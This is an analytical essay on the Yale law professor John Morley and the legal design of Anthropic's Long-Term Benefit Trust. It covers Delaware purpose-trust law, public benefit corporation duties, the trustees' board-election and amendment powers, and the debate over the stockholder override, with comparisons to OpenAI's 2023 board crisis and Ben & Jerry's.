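# John Morley and the Legal Design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

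## John Morley's work on trusts and business organizations before Anthropic

John D. Morley is a professor at Yale Law School who studies trusts, investment funds and other legal forms that people use to run businesses together. In 2023 he helped design the Long-Term Benefit Trust for Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of its board. That October, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explained the arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* and disclosed that they had served as the company's outside counsel. A biography on the legal education site TalksOnLaw, *Prof. John Morley*, lists him as the primary drafter of the trust agreement and the Trust's principal legal counsel since its founding.

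Anthropic had a fairly specific use for a trusts lawyer. In most corporations, shareholders elect the directors and expect a return on their investment. Anthropic's founders wanted some of the votes for directors to be held by people who would not gain from the profits. But votes come with shares, and someone has to own the shares. A trustee is the law's standard example of an owner who may not keep the benefits of ownership.

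Morley earned his law degree from Yale in 2006. According to Justia's *John D. Morley*, he practiced corporate and securities law at Covington & Burling and then became executive director of Yale's Center for the Study of Corporate Law. He moved to the University of Virginia in July 2010. Seal's *Business Law Scholar Joins Faculty* (2010) reported that he taught trusts and estates there, alongside securities regulation. He returned to Yale in 2013 and now holds the Augustus E. Lines chair.

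Morley's public record on AI governance consists essentially of the October 2023 article. He also discusses AI on *New Law Order*, a TalksOnLaw podcast he co-hosts, but the subject there is software's effect on law firms and their billing. The 2023 article's endnotes cite the Delaware code and none of his own scholarship, so any connection between that scholarship and the Trust is an inference, though the two closely resemble each other in places.

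### Trusts, and trusts with no beneficiary

In a trust, a settlor transfers property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must manage it for a beneficiary. The trustee's main fiduciary duties are loyalty, which forbids using the property for personal benefit, and care in managing it.

Morley (2016), in *The Common Law Corporation*, traced the trust to medieval English landowners who wanted to avoid what amounted to death taxes. The taxes fell on land a man owned when he died, so he transferred the land to friends beforehand and relied on them to pass it to his wife or children. The common law courts regarded the friends as the owners, so dishonest friends could keep the land. From the 1390s, a cheated beneficiary could go to the Court of Chancery to recover the land itself, sometimes even from someone the trustee had transferred it to, and to make the trustee answer questions under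 oath. The Chancery eventually protected the property from the trustee's personal creditors as well.

All of these remedies need a beneficiary who will complain. A settlor may instead leave money for a purpose, with nobody in particular entitled to it. English judges mostly concluded that nobody could then sue a trustee who spent the money on himself, and that a trust nobody could enforce was invalid. The standard authority is *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), in which a woman left property to the bishop for whatever objects of benevolence and liberality he approved. The court would not uphold the gift because it could find no one in whose favor to order performance, and her next of kin took the property. Judges allowed a few exceptions, mainly for graves, monuments and pets.

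Charitable trusts were a major exception, because although they have no named beneficiaries either, the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. The trust's purpose must be charitable, which under the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) means religious, charitable, scientific, literary or educational. A trust created to vote shares in a profit-seeking company would not fit easily into that list.

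The Delaware General Assembly took another approach. Its *Senate Bill No. 312* expanded the state code's subchapter on cemeteries and retitled it "Trusts for Cemeteries and Other Noncharitable Purposes." Under section 3556 of title 12, which is in that subchapter, a trust for any declared purpose is valid so long as the purpose is not impossible to attain, even if no identifiable person benefits. Because such a trust may have no beneficiary who can sue, the settlor names someone to enforce it, and if no such person is left, the Court of Chancery appoints one. That was already the rule when Anthropic created its Trust. The General Assembly's *HB 103* (2025), which the governor signed in August 2025, gave this person the title of "enforcer" and made the enforcer a fiduciary unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. It also confirmed that a settlor may give one person the exclusive right to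 sue.

The Delaware statute gives the public little power to police a trust of this kind. Under the current text, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, a person who wants the court to appoint or remove an enforcer needs an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest", unless the trust's terms are more generous. Most people presumably have only a general public interest in a trust whose purpose is the good of humanity. The settlor can also sue, under a separate section of the Delaware Code (2025). Otherwise, whoever writes the trust agreement chooses the enforcers, and Anthropic's agreement gives the role to the company and to certain large, long-standing groups of its stockholders.

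Lawyers had put businesses into purpose trusts before. Oregon passed a law for "stewardship trusts" in 2019. The reasoning, according to the Oregon State Bar (2025), is that people who do not profit directly from their business decisions can attend to the company's long-term health and to its employees. The bar also notes that the Uniform Trust Code, the model that many states follow, places restrictions on such trusts, including a 21-year limit on enforcement. Delaware's Section 3556 has no time limit, which makes Delaware more convenient for a trust that is supposed to last.

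### What a public benefit corporation permits

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation before it had a Trust. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must ultimately run it for its stockholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Craigslist's two controlling stockholders, founder Craig Newmark and chief executive Jim Buckmaster, defended putting the site's community ahead of profit. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that people who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders.

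A public benefit corporation removes that obstacle. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit stated in the certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state. In Anthropic's certificate, that benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

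Morley and colleagues write that the form "allows" the board to pursue all of this at once. The statute is worded more strongly, requiring that directors "shall" balance these aims, but "allows" is closer to how the duty works. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors meet the duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so poor that no person of sound judgment would approve it, a test that few boards with competent lawyers will fail.

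Under section 367, only stockholders can sue over the balance, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, a 2% holding is worth $2 billion. People harmed by the company's products cannot sue over the balance, and neither can a charity that shares the company's mission.

Stockholders also elect the directors, so investors can vote out a board that they think takes the mission too seriously. If a board neglects the mission, the people who object will mostly have no vote. Since 2020, the board and a simple majority of the outstanding shares have also been able to drop the public benefit status. The public benefit form therefore protects directors who want to honor a mission, but it gives nobody outside the stockholders the power to require directors to honor it. Giving someone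 that power means giving votes to a person or group whose job is to protect the mission.

### The trust as a substitute for the corporation

In *The Common Law Corporation*, Morley argues that for centuries the trust, which lawyers today associate mostly with family money, was also an ordinary and good way to run a large business. He went through old case reports and treatises and found that judges had granted businesses whose property belonged to trustees nearly all the features that historians had credited the corporation with inventing. Those features made big companies possible, and they include limited liability (investors lose no more than they put in), tradable shares, and a pool of assets that the owners' personal creditors cannot seize.

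One of Morley's cases is a London water company. Thomas Houghton leased a water supply from the city, assigned the lease to four trustees, and had them divide the profits into 900 shares for sale to the public at £10 each. The buyers were technically beneficiaries of a trust, but in practice they looked like stockholders. The pipe delivered six tons of water an hour instead of nineteen, and the company stopped paying rent. We know about the company from the lawsuit that followed.

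His numbers come from an official count in 1845, just after Parliament had let companies incorporate by simple registration. Of 966 English companies with more than 25 shareholders, the registrar could confidently identify 84 as corporations. Morley takes the other 882 to have been trusts, four of which incorporated when given the choice.

Morley's figure of 882 assumes that a company was a trust whenever the register does not show it to be a corporation. He has decent support for this, since 209 of the 224 unincorporated companies in a separate sample held their property through trustees. The refusal of existing companies to incorporate is harder to interpret. Incorporating cost five pounds and brought audits and public disclosure, and these companies may simply have stayed as they were. Morley replies that these burdens were modest, so whatever owners expected to gain from incorporation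 must have been smaller still. That seems right as far as it goes, but it shows only what owners at the time thought incorporation was worth, and the form was new to most of them. He also concedes that limited liability was the trust's weakest feature.

This history is relevant to the later design because it shows how much drafters could change. By default, trustees had almost no powers and could invest only in land and government securities. Businesses overrode these rules with their own trust terms, some of which instructed the trustees to follow a board of directors. They could also form a trust privately, without public filings, which is convenient for founders but makes the terms harder for outsiders to read.

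Victorian trustees held the whole business and might take orders from a board, whereas Anthropic's trustees choose the board and hold shares with almost no financial value. Anthropic's trust also doesn't fit easily into Morley's later classification of trusts. *Trust Law* (2019), which he wrote with Robert Sitkoff, a trusts scholar at Harvard, divides American trusts into donative and commercial branches and puts charitable trusts in the donative branch. Anthropic's trust is hard to place in either branch because it exists to steer a company toward a mission, which is neither a gift to anyone nor quite a business deal.

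### Investors who give up control

Morley's work on investment funds concerns investors who accept almost no control over their money. In *The Separation of Funds and Managers*, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2014, he observed that nearly every fund keeps its investments in one entity and its managers, staff and offices in another. The investors own the fund but not the management company, and in a typical hedge fund they cannot fire the manager even by unanimous vote.

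Critics had long seen this arrangement as a bad deal for investors. John Bogle, the founder of the fund company Vanguard, argued that it puts managers and investors in conflict because investors can neither control the managers nor share in their profits. Morley thinks investors are better off with the restrictions, partly because most of them can leave. A mutual fund shareholder can return the shares for cash on any business day, and a hedge fund investor can usually do so every month or quarter. Managers also tend to have strong pay incentives. Fund investors want exposure to a portfolio, not to the fortunes of a management firm, and a manager who is free of any one fund's control can run several at once and spread the costs across them.

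Anthropic resembles an investment fund in that investors supply the money and other people choose most of the directors, but its stockholders lack the ability to withdraw their money, which Morley's theory relies on most. A stockholder who dislikes the trustees' choices has to find a buyer for the shares, and the sale takes no money out of the company. Private equity investors cannot redeem either, but their funds wind up after a fixed term, usually five to ten years. The theory still gives a reason not to assume that investors with few votes have been cheated.

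Exit can also cause an organization to collapse. Morley studied three dozen law firm failures. According to TalksOnLaw's summary of his explanation, the partners who own a firm are also its workers, and they can leave. When a partner who brings in a lot of business leaves, profits per partner fall, which gives the next partner a reason to leave, much like a bank run.

### Dividing a trustee's job

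The part of Morley's earlier work closest to the Anthropic agreement is the Uniform Directed Trust Act. In a directed trust, someone other than the trustee holds some of the power. For example, a parent might want a bank to manage a son's money, but someone who knows the son and his addiction to decide when he receives any. Trust companies had built much of their business on such arrangements, while the law stayed unclear about who was responsible when things went wrong. The Uniform Law Commission, which writes model statutes for the states, took up the problem with Sitkoff as chair of the drafting committee and Morley as its reporter. The Commission approved the act in July 2017, and 22 states have since adopted it.

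Morley and Sitkoff (2018), in *Making Directed Trusts Work*, explain that under the Act's main rule, anyone who holds a power over the trust (a "trust director") owes the same fiduciary duties as a trustee in a similar position. The trustee who carries out a director's instruction is liable only for willful misconduct. A settlor cannot remove the director's duties by calling the director an adviser or a protector. A director can hold nearly any kind of power, including the power to vote shares that the trust holds.

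The Act lets the settlor decide which powers each person gets, while South Dakota's statute grants powers in standard bundles, so an accountant asked only to value assets may also get authority to buy and sell them. The Act does require a minimum of fiduciary duty. *A New Direction for Directed Trusts*, a TalksOnLaw interview with Morley, reports that no drafter can waive a director's duty of loyalty entirely. The Act also sets no ranking among directors who disagree, and Morley remarks in the interview that it gives drafters enough freedom to create serious problems for themselves.

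Morley says the Act's compromise on liability drew criticism from both sides. Nenno (2020), writing from the Wilmington Trust Company in Delaware, put the Act's approach under the heading "unsatisfactory" in *Directed Trusts*.

The Act also lets settlors divide duties among cotrustees as they would between a director and a trustee. Anthropic's Trust has a similar division. Five Voting Trustees make the decisions, while the Administrative Trustee, a Delaware trust institution, holds a few narrow powers meant to keep the Trust under Delaware's courts and law. Morley and Sitkoff also use the term "administrative trustee" for a trustee who acts on somebody else's directions. The Act does not govern the Trust because Delaware has its own directed-trust statute, from which the Act's drafters borrowed the willful misconduct standard. But the two professors had recommended the Act as a checklist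 for drafters in states that never adopted it, and Morley, who was its reporter, probably used it that way.

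## The design of the Trust as Morley and his co-authors explained it in 2023

Anthropic's founders had planned something like the Trust since 2021. The documents for their Series A investment round that year provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company improved the legal structure and looked for suitable members. Anthropic announced the finished version in September 2023. A note at the end of the announcement thanked the outside lawyers who had helped to design the structure and to "red team" it, meaning to look for ways of defeating it. The note listed Morley first, then David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, and then Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors.

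Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe Feldman and Berman as close collaborators. None of them has said who wrote which part. The description of Morley as the trust agreement's primary drafter comes from his speaker page at TalksOnLaw, and speakers often supply such biographies themselves. The claim is still plausible, since he was the trusts specialist among the three. Some biographies date his work to 2024, but the trustees were in place by the September 2023 announcement.

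The article by Morley and colleagues appeared a month later on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. In only about a thousand words, it describes a trust agreement that outsiders could not yet read. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic made the agreement public in October 2026 by filing it as an exhibit to its stock market registration. Until then, outsiders could check the article mainly against the certificate of incorporation, which Delaware gives to anyone who asks. A blogger who follows AI companies' safety practices obtained a copy in June 2024 and published the main clauses in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

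### Why the company wanted a different kind of stockholder

Morley and his co-authors attribute the reasons for the Trust to the founders' beliefs. The founders thought that AI might soon become immensely powerful, while few laws or social norms yet constrained the companies building it. They also thought that a company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The lawyers therefore needed a design that would still let the company attract investors.

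Anthropic argued that customers, workers and suppliers can refuse a bad deal with a company or demand more in return. The general public has no contract with an AI company, so it has no way to charge the company for a national security risk or pay it for a benefit. The larger these effects on outsiders, which economists call externalities, the less Anthropic expected ordinary corporate governance to serve the public. Even in a public benefit corporation, stockholders elect the directors, and companies often pay directors in stock, which gives them another reason to put investors first.

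The founders' two beliefs are in some tension. If safety and profit always went together, investors would presumably pick much the same directors as the trustees, and the Trust would have little to do. Anthropic answered that safety and profit mostly coincide in daily business, where it did not expect the trustees to intervene. It wanted the Trust for rare decisions with extreme consequences. The trustees could, for example, ensure that the company's leaders had a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even when a rival might reach the market first.

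### Electing directors

Since only stockholders can elect directors, the lawyers made the trustees stockholders. When Anthropic closed its Series C round in 2023, it amended its certificate to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The shares are few, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The trustees would elect one of the five directors at first, then two, and finally three, a majority of the board.

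Each step depended on the passage of time or on fundraising, and Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect a majority within four years in any event. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the rule for the last step, which would come on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Anthropic raised money quickly. According to AI Lab Watch, the trustees would gain their second seat in July 2024 and their third that November, about two and a half years before the deadline.

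Anthropic said it started slowly because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure and because it suspected that a young company works best with few people to consult. Checks on the company would matter more as it grew and affected society more. Tying the steps to fundraising makes some sense on this view, because the money a company has raised is a rough measure of its size.

Anthropic also created a board seat for the Series C and later investors, so that investors would keep a direct voice. Under the certificate that AI Lab Watch obtained, holders of preferred stock (the kind that venture investors usually buy) elect one of the two directors whom the trustees do not choose, and holders of voting common stock elect the other.

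### Notice and information

As holders of the Class T stock, the trustees also receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company's business or organization. For instance, Anthropic must give them five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the total votes. loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer who read the September 2026 version of the certificate, found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the list also covers the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model. The trustees cannot veto these actions, but loops guesses that the notice gives them time to act through the directors they have elected.

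The trustees' right to information matters a good deal because five days is not long to understand a sale of control. Under a separate agreement with the company, they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain purposes, and Morley and colleagues give two examples rather than a full list. It can protect customers' confidential information, and it can avoid clearly unreasonable expense or effort that manifestly exceeds the benefit to the Trust. The second exception favors the trustees, since the company could not use it to refuse a request that is merely expensive or inconvenient.

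The word "resources" could matter as much as "information". Trustees with other full-time jobs may need staff or an outside expert to understand a technical report, and the agreement seems to let them ask the company for that help. They would still get most of their information about Anthropic from the company itself.

### Choosing the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the chair. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity; Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center to work on AI safety; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, which supports charitable projects.

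After that, the trustees choose their own successors, as the directors of a nonprofit hospital often do. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but need not follow them. Each trustee serves one year at a time. Morley and his co-authors explain that the short terms are meant to have the trustees reevaluate one another often.

These rules keep the company from replacing trustees it dislikes, but they also mean that no outsider votes on whether the trustees are doing well. One-year terms make it easy to drop a trustee who has stopped paying attention or one who keeps disagreeing with the other four. The Administrative Trustee has no say in these appointments.

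### What the trustees must pursue, and who can sue them

Anthropic's lawyers copied the company's aims into the Trust's purpose. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people its conduct affects. They must therefore consider profit, although they may not share in it. A trustee who voted to shut the company down over a trivial risk, with no thought for the investors, would have trouble defending the vote under the Trust's terms.

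Morley and his co-authors do not say how much stock a group of investors must hold, or for how long, before it, like the company, can enforce the Trust. AI Lab Watch worried at first that the right to enforce gave Anthropic or its investors a straightforward way to subvert the Trust. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the post reports that an unnamed independent person thought the clause was normal under Delaware law and relevant only if the trustees break the rules.

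The reassuring opinion fits the statute better, because enforcing a trust means holding the trustees to its terms, which is much less than telling them how to vote. But the choice of enforcers still favors some complaints over others. Investors who think the trustees have neglected profit may be able to sue if they hold enough stock, while members of the public who think the trustees have neglected safety cannot. Founders or employees who care about the mission might qualify as long-term stockholders, and the company itself could sue. But its board would normally decide whether to do so, and once the trustees elect most of the board, their own appointees would have to approve a suit against them.

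### Three ways to amend the Trust

Nobody had tried a structure like this before, and both Anthropic and its lawyers called it an experiment. They wanted to be able to fix it without making it easy to undo. The trust agreement, the certificate and the key contracts between the company and the Trust therefore follow the same procedures for any amendment that could materially alter the Trust or its rights.

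The trustees and the stockholders can amend the Trust together. The trustees and the directors can also amend it, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic expected most changes to happen in one of these two ways. Morley and his co-authors justify both procedures in general terms, saying that a novel arrangement needs flexibility but also has to last. They do not explain why the directors' role ends when it does. The likely reason is that the trustees could otherwise rewrite the terms with directors they had picked themselves, without the stockholders' agreement.

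The third procedure is the stockholder override, which lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and his co-authors call it "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" that protects the stockholders' interests. Critics soon made it their main objection to the Trust. The required supermajority grows over time because the company will have learned more about how the arrangement works and will have less need to revise it, and because the commitment will matter more as the technology becomes more powerful.

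Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages in 2023, but the certificate that AI Lab Watch obtained contains figures for amending its own provisions on the Trust. Stockholders could meet the threshold either by winning approval from each of three groups voting separately or through one combined vote. The figures were due to rise a year after the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board, which by AI Lab Watch's dates meant November 2025.

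| Who votes | Approval needed at first | Approval needed after the increase |
|---|---|---|
| *Separate votes:* founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| *Separate votes:* Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| *Separate votes:* other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| *Or one combined vote:* all voting shares except Class T | 75% | 85% |

At first, then, a simple majority in each of the three groups was enough to approve a change, which is less than the word "supermajority" suggests. The founders could block that option by voting against it as a group. In the combined vote, any holders, including the founders, could block a change if they had more than 25% of the votes, a threshold that later fell to 15%.

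An amendment to these parts of the certificate also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five that means four directors, so once the trustees had elected three, at least two of those three had to agree. Stockholders therefore could not get around the Trust by rewriting the certificate alone. This is hard to reconcile with an override that works without the trustees, unless the override is in the trust agreement. AI Lab Watch suspected in 2024 that it was, and loops reached the same view based on the 2026 certificate. Morley and his co-authors had written that the documents used harmonized procedures, so the stockholder percentages in the trust agreement were probably similar, but outsiders could not confirm this at the time.

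### How the trustees could oppose a model release

Suppose that the trustees can elect three of the five directors, and that Anthropic plans to release a model they consider too dangerous. The trustees first have to learn of the plan. Their right to advance notice may not help, because offering a model to customers is different from transferring the model itself to another company, and none of the examples anyone has drawn from the certificate is an ordinary release. The trustees would more likely hear of the plan from the company or a director.

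The trustees can then ask for the safety test results. Anthropic could remove confidential customer data from the documents, but it would struggle to argue that the cost of handing over an existing report is clearly unreasonable. If the results worry the trustees, they can tell the chief executive and the directors, who don't have to do what the trustees ask.

The trustees have no power to order a delay, and they cannot force one through a stockholder vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, Class T stock has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. A lawsuit over the balance between profit and mission is also unpromising, because the Trust's few shares almost certainly fall far short of the 2% needed to bring one.

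That leaves the board, which selects and oversees the chief executive and can stop a release. If the two other directors favor going ahead, all three Class T directors have to vote against the release to stop it. Delaware law expects directors to use their own judgment rather than act as the trustees' delegates, and these directors must also weigh the stockholders' financial interests. A Class T director could read the same test results, decide in good faith that the model is safe enough, and vote for the release without breaching any duty.

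If that happens, the trustees can remove the director and elect another. They would need a qualified person willing to join the board during a dispute, and the new director would need time to study the evidence, since the law protects only informed decisions. Anthropic might release the model in the meantime. With the new director, the board could still withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it could not recall a copy that another company already had. That may be why the certificate provides for notice before a transfer.

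The power to remove directors is probably more useful before a dispute than during one. Directors who know that the trustees can replace them have a reason to ask about test results early, and executives who answer to those directors have a reason to run the tests properly. Anthropic described the Trust in a similar way, expecting the board to make the important decisions and the trustees to affect the directors' incentives.

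Stockholders who wanted the release could sue the trustees for neglecting the financial side of the Trust's purpose if they qualified as enforcers. They would have to show that the trustees had broken the trust's terms, not merely made a cautious choice. With enough votes, they could instead use the override without having to prove that the trustees had done anything wrong.

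## The debate over whether such a design can bind an AI company, 2023 to mid-2026

Three weeks after Morley and his co-authors explained the Trust, a crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, tested a related design. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, whose directors still controlled the business that built and sold its AI models. They chose their own successors and had no duty to make money for investors, whom OpenAI had advised to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation". On paper they had more power than Anthropic's trustees were due to get, because they could dismiss the chief executive themselves.

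On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter 2026) gives a day-by-day account of what followed. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI, had only a few minutes' warning. When OpenAI's strategy chief argued that the directors could have no duty to let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Microsoft then offered Altman a job, and more than nine in ten of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow him. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, signed it too. On November 22 the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Of the four directors, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

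The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody outvoted them or beat them in court. They lost because the company would have had almost no staff left. They may not have been defending safety. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns.

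### Whether it could happen at Anthropic

Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not. One reason, he told TIME in May 2024, was that even the directors the trustees elect owe duties to Anthropic's stockholders. OpenAI's directors owed their investors no such duties.

This difference is real, but it limits the reasons directors can give for a decision more than their powers. An Anthropic director could hardly defend a decision by arguing that the mission permitted the company's destruction, because the law also requires directors to weigh stockholders' financial interests. But boards can dismiss chief executives, and a court applying the lenient test for public benefit corporations would be unlikely to reverse a carefully considered dismissal.

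Anthropic's voting rules may matter more. By 2026 the trustees could elect four of seven directors, or 57% of the board. Fried and Reiter found a clause in the certificate that may require 61% of the directors to approve some decisions, unless the director elected by preferred stockholders agrees. An unpublished agreement with investors lists those decisions. If dismissing the chief executive is one of them, the directors elected by the trustees could not do it alone, although they could still vote down others' proposals.

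None of this would help with the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's employees own stock and can leave for a competitor. Its investors are also its suppliers. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that Anthropic agreed to use Amazon as a primary cloud provider and to develop future models on Amazon's chips. Israel told TIME that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, but Microsoft had not needed votes to get Altman back. His claim is more convincing as a prediction that Anthropic's directors would not attempt what OpenAI's board did. That would reassure investors, but it also suggests that the Trust has limited influence, and TIME concluded that the Trust's directors would face similar incentives to the rest of the board.

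### The charge that the Trust may be powerless

Some people who cared about AI safety thought the Trust was too weak. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the site obtained the certificate, pointed out that Anthropic had not said how many votes the stockholder override required. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach the threshold. They might never need to use the override, because trustees who knew about it could avoid doing anything stockholders disliked.

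AI Lab Watch also inferred from the secrecy that Anthropic was probably hiding a weak percentage, since publishing the number would do the company no harm. A reader replied that the terms might be strong, and that after OpenAI's crisis Anthropic might not want customers and potential investors discussing how much power the trustees had. Either explanation fits the facts, so the secrecy was poor evidence of whether the terms were weak.

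Another reader objected to the word "powerless", arguing that it would apply to the Trust only if investors could stop it trivially, for instance with a simple majority. The reader put the chance of that below 5%. Others asked whether OpenAI's board had been powerless to remove Altman. The board had the formal power, and the reader thought that a dismissal in slightly different circumstances could have succeeded. The disagreement was partly about the word's definition, but it also separated the question of whether stockholders can legally cancel the trustees' actions from the question of whether the trustees could get their way even if stockholders could not.

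Part of the charge failed quickly. Israel said Amazon and Google would not count toward the supermajority because they had no voting shares. The certificate then provided the missing numbers, at least for changes to its own provisions on the Trust. AI Lab Watch thought requiring approval by 75% of the board would protect the Trust well against such changes, and counted the absence of bad surprises as a small point in Anthropic's favor.

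The certificate did not show who held the voting stock or how easily the company could create more of it. The trust agreement was still secret. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter still described the supermajority needed to amend the Trust as unspecified.

They did have an estimate that, early in 2026, each of the seven co-founders owned slightly less than 2% of Anthropic, or about 13% together. Non-voting shares aren't counted, which raises the founders' share of the votes. If, for illustration, a fifth of all shares had no vote and the founders could vote all of theirs, their 13% of the company would be about 16% of the votes. That would be just enough to defeat a change under the 85% threshold that the certificate set from November 2025. The founders could already block the separate group votes.

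If the trust agreement used similar thresholds, outside investors probably could not have overridden the Trust while the founders were united in opposing an override. But the founders also run the company. If the trustees tried to stop a release that the founders wanted, the founders and the investors would be on the same side, and the trustees would depend on employees and other stockholders having enough votes to block the override and being willing to use them.

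Readers of the certificate also asked why Anthropic had not made the Trust charitable. The certificate gives no reason, but it would be odd for a charity to consider stockholders' profits. Because the Trust is not charitable, it has no attorney general to enforce it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks who will police the Trust instead, since stockholders will presumably not sue trustees who let the company do something unsafe and profitable.

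One reader wondered whether the trustees had a positive duty to ensure that Anthropic made a profit. The published descriptions do not describe a duty that strong, and Fried and Reiter conclude that the trustees can weigh profit, the mission and other people's interests however they wish. Fan and Nguyen are less sure that the trustees have this freedom. Courts defer to directors' business decisions but may examine trustees' decisions more strictly, so trustees who removed a director might have to justify it carefully.

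### Ben & Jerry's and the case for the override

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, worry about the opposite problem, that people like the trustees may do too much. They call such people "guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can put a mission ahead of what investors want. A company can pay a manager according to profit, but nobody can measure "the benefit of humanity" well enough to pay a guardian for it. Guardians also answer to nobody who can replace them. They may therefore do too little, which is the usual criticism, or do too much and harm both the investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

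The evidence comes mainly from Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a separate board controlled by independent directors, who chose their successors and protected the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about twenty years. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought selling the ice cream there was inconsistent with its mission. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the directors and Unilever ended up in court.

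In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, although the directors had wanted to end those sales. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new owner introduced term limits that forced out the board's chair and two other directors. The rest of the independent directors resigned, and former directors are challenging the changes in court.

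Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, says Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. One ice cream license is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The harm to the directors' own aim is easier to establish, since the licensee got better terms than it had before.

Fried and Reiter's second case is OpenAI. Its directors put the investors at risk, Altman stayed, and some of the researchers best known for caring about safety eventually left to start competitors. This example is weaker because the directors may have had other motives, as Fried and Reiter concede, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if the board had done nothing. Researchers who leave can also work on safety elsewhere.

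Fried and Reiter are not reassured that some companies controlled by foundations or trusts, including the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, have done well for decades. The Hershey trust uses the company's dividends to support a school, so its trustees want profits as much as any investor does, while an AI company's mission may require it to give up profits. That leaves three comparable companies, and Anthropic is the only one whose investors can remove the guardians.

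Fried and Reiter call the stockholder override a "kill switch" and think it may explain why Anthropic has had no such crisis. Trustees who know that stockholders can remove them will avoid anything that a large supermajority strongly opposes. They expect that if humanity really were in danger, most stockholders would not want to use the override, and that fear of public criticism or government action might restrain those who did. Fried told Gioino that the override makes the arrangement workable, but that nobody has tested it.

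The paper acknowledges comments from Morley, Noah Feldman and eighteen other people, which does not mean that any of them agrees with it. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

AI Lab Watch thinks the override could be a fatal weakness, while Fried and Reiter consider it a necessary restraint. Both expect it to affect the trustees mostly through fear, but they disagree about which mistakes the threat would prevent. Fried and Reiter accept that it makes trustees more likely to do too little. AI Lab Watch allows that somebody should perhaps have power over the Trust, and objects mainly to the secrecy.

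The answer depends on how stockholders behave when the danger is uncertain. Fried and Reiter's reassurance is most convincing when everyone can see the danger, but then the company's managers would probably stop on their own. The trustees are most useful when test results are ambiguous, a delay would be expensive, and the people who would pay for it have honest reasons to think it unnecessary. Under those same conditions, a supermajority could decide that the trustees were being unreasonable. A high threshold lets a minority of cautious stockholders protect the trustees, but it cannot improve the majority's judgment.

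### Employees and suppliers as the source of pressure

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" for the way public companies lose their social commitments. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell to a bidder who plans to pollute, since one person's shares will not decide the outcome. Managers expect this and pollute first, to keep the share price up and deter the bidder.

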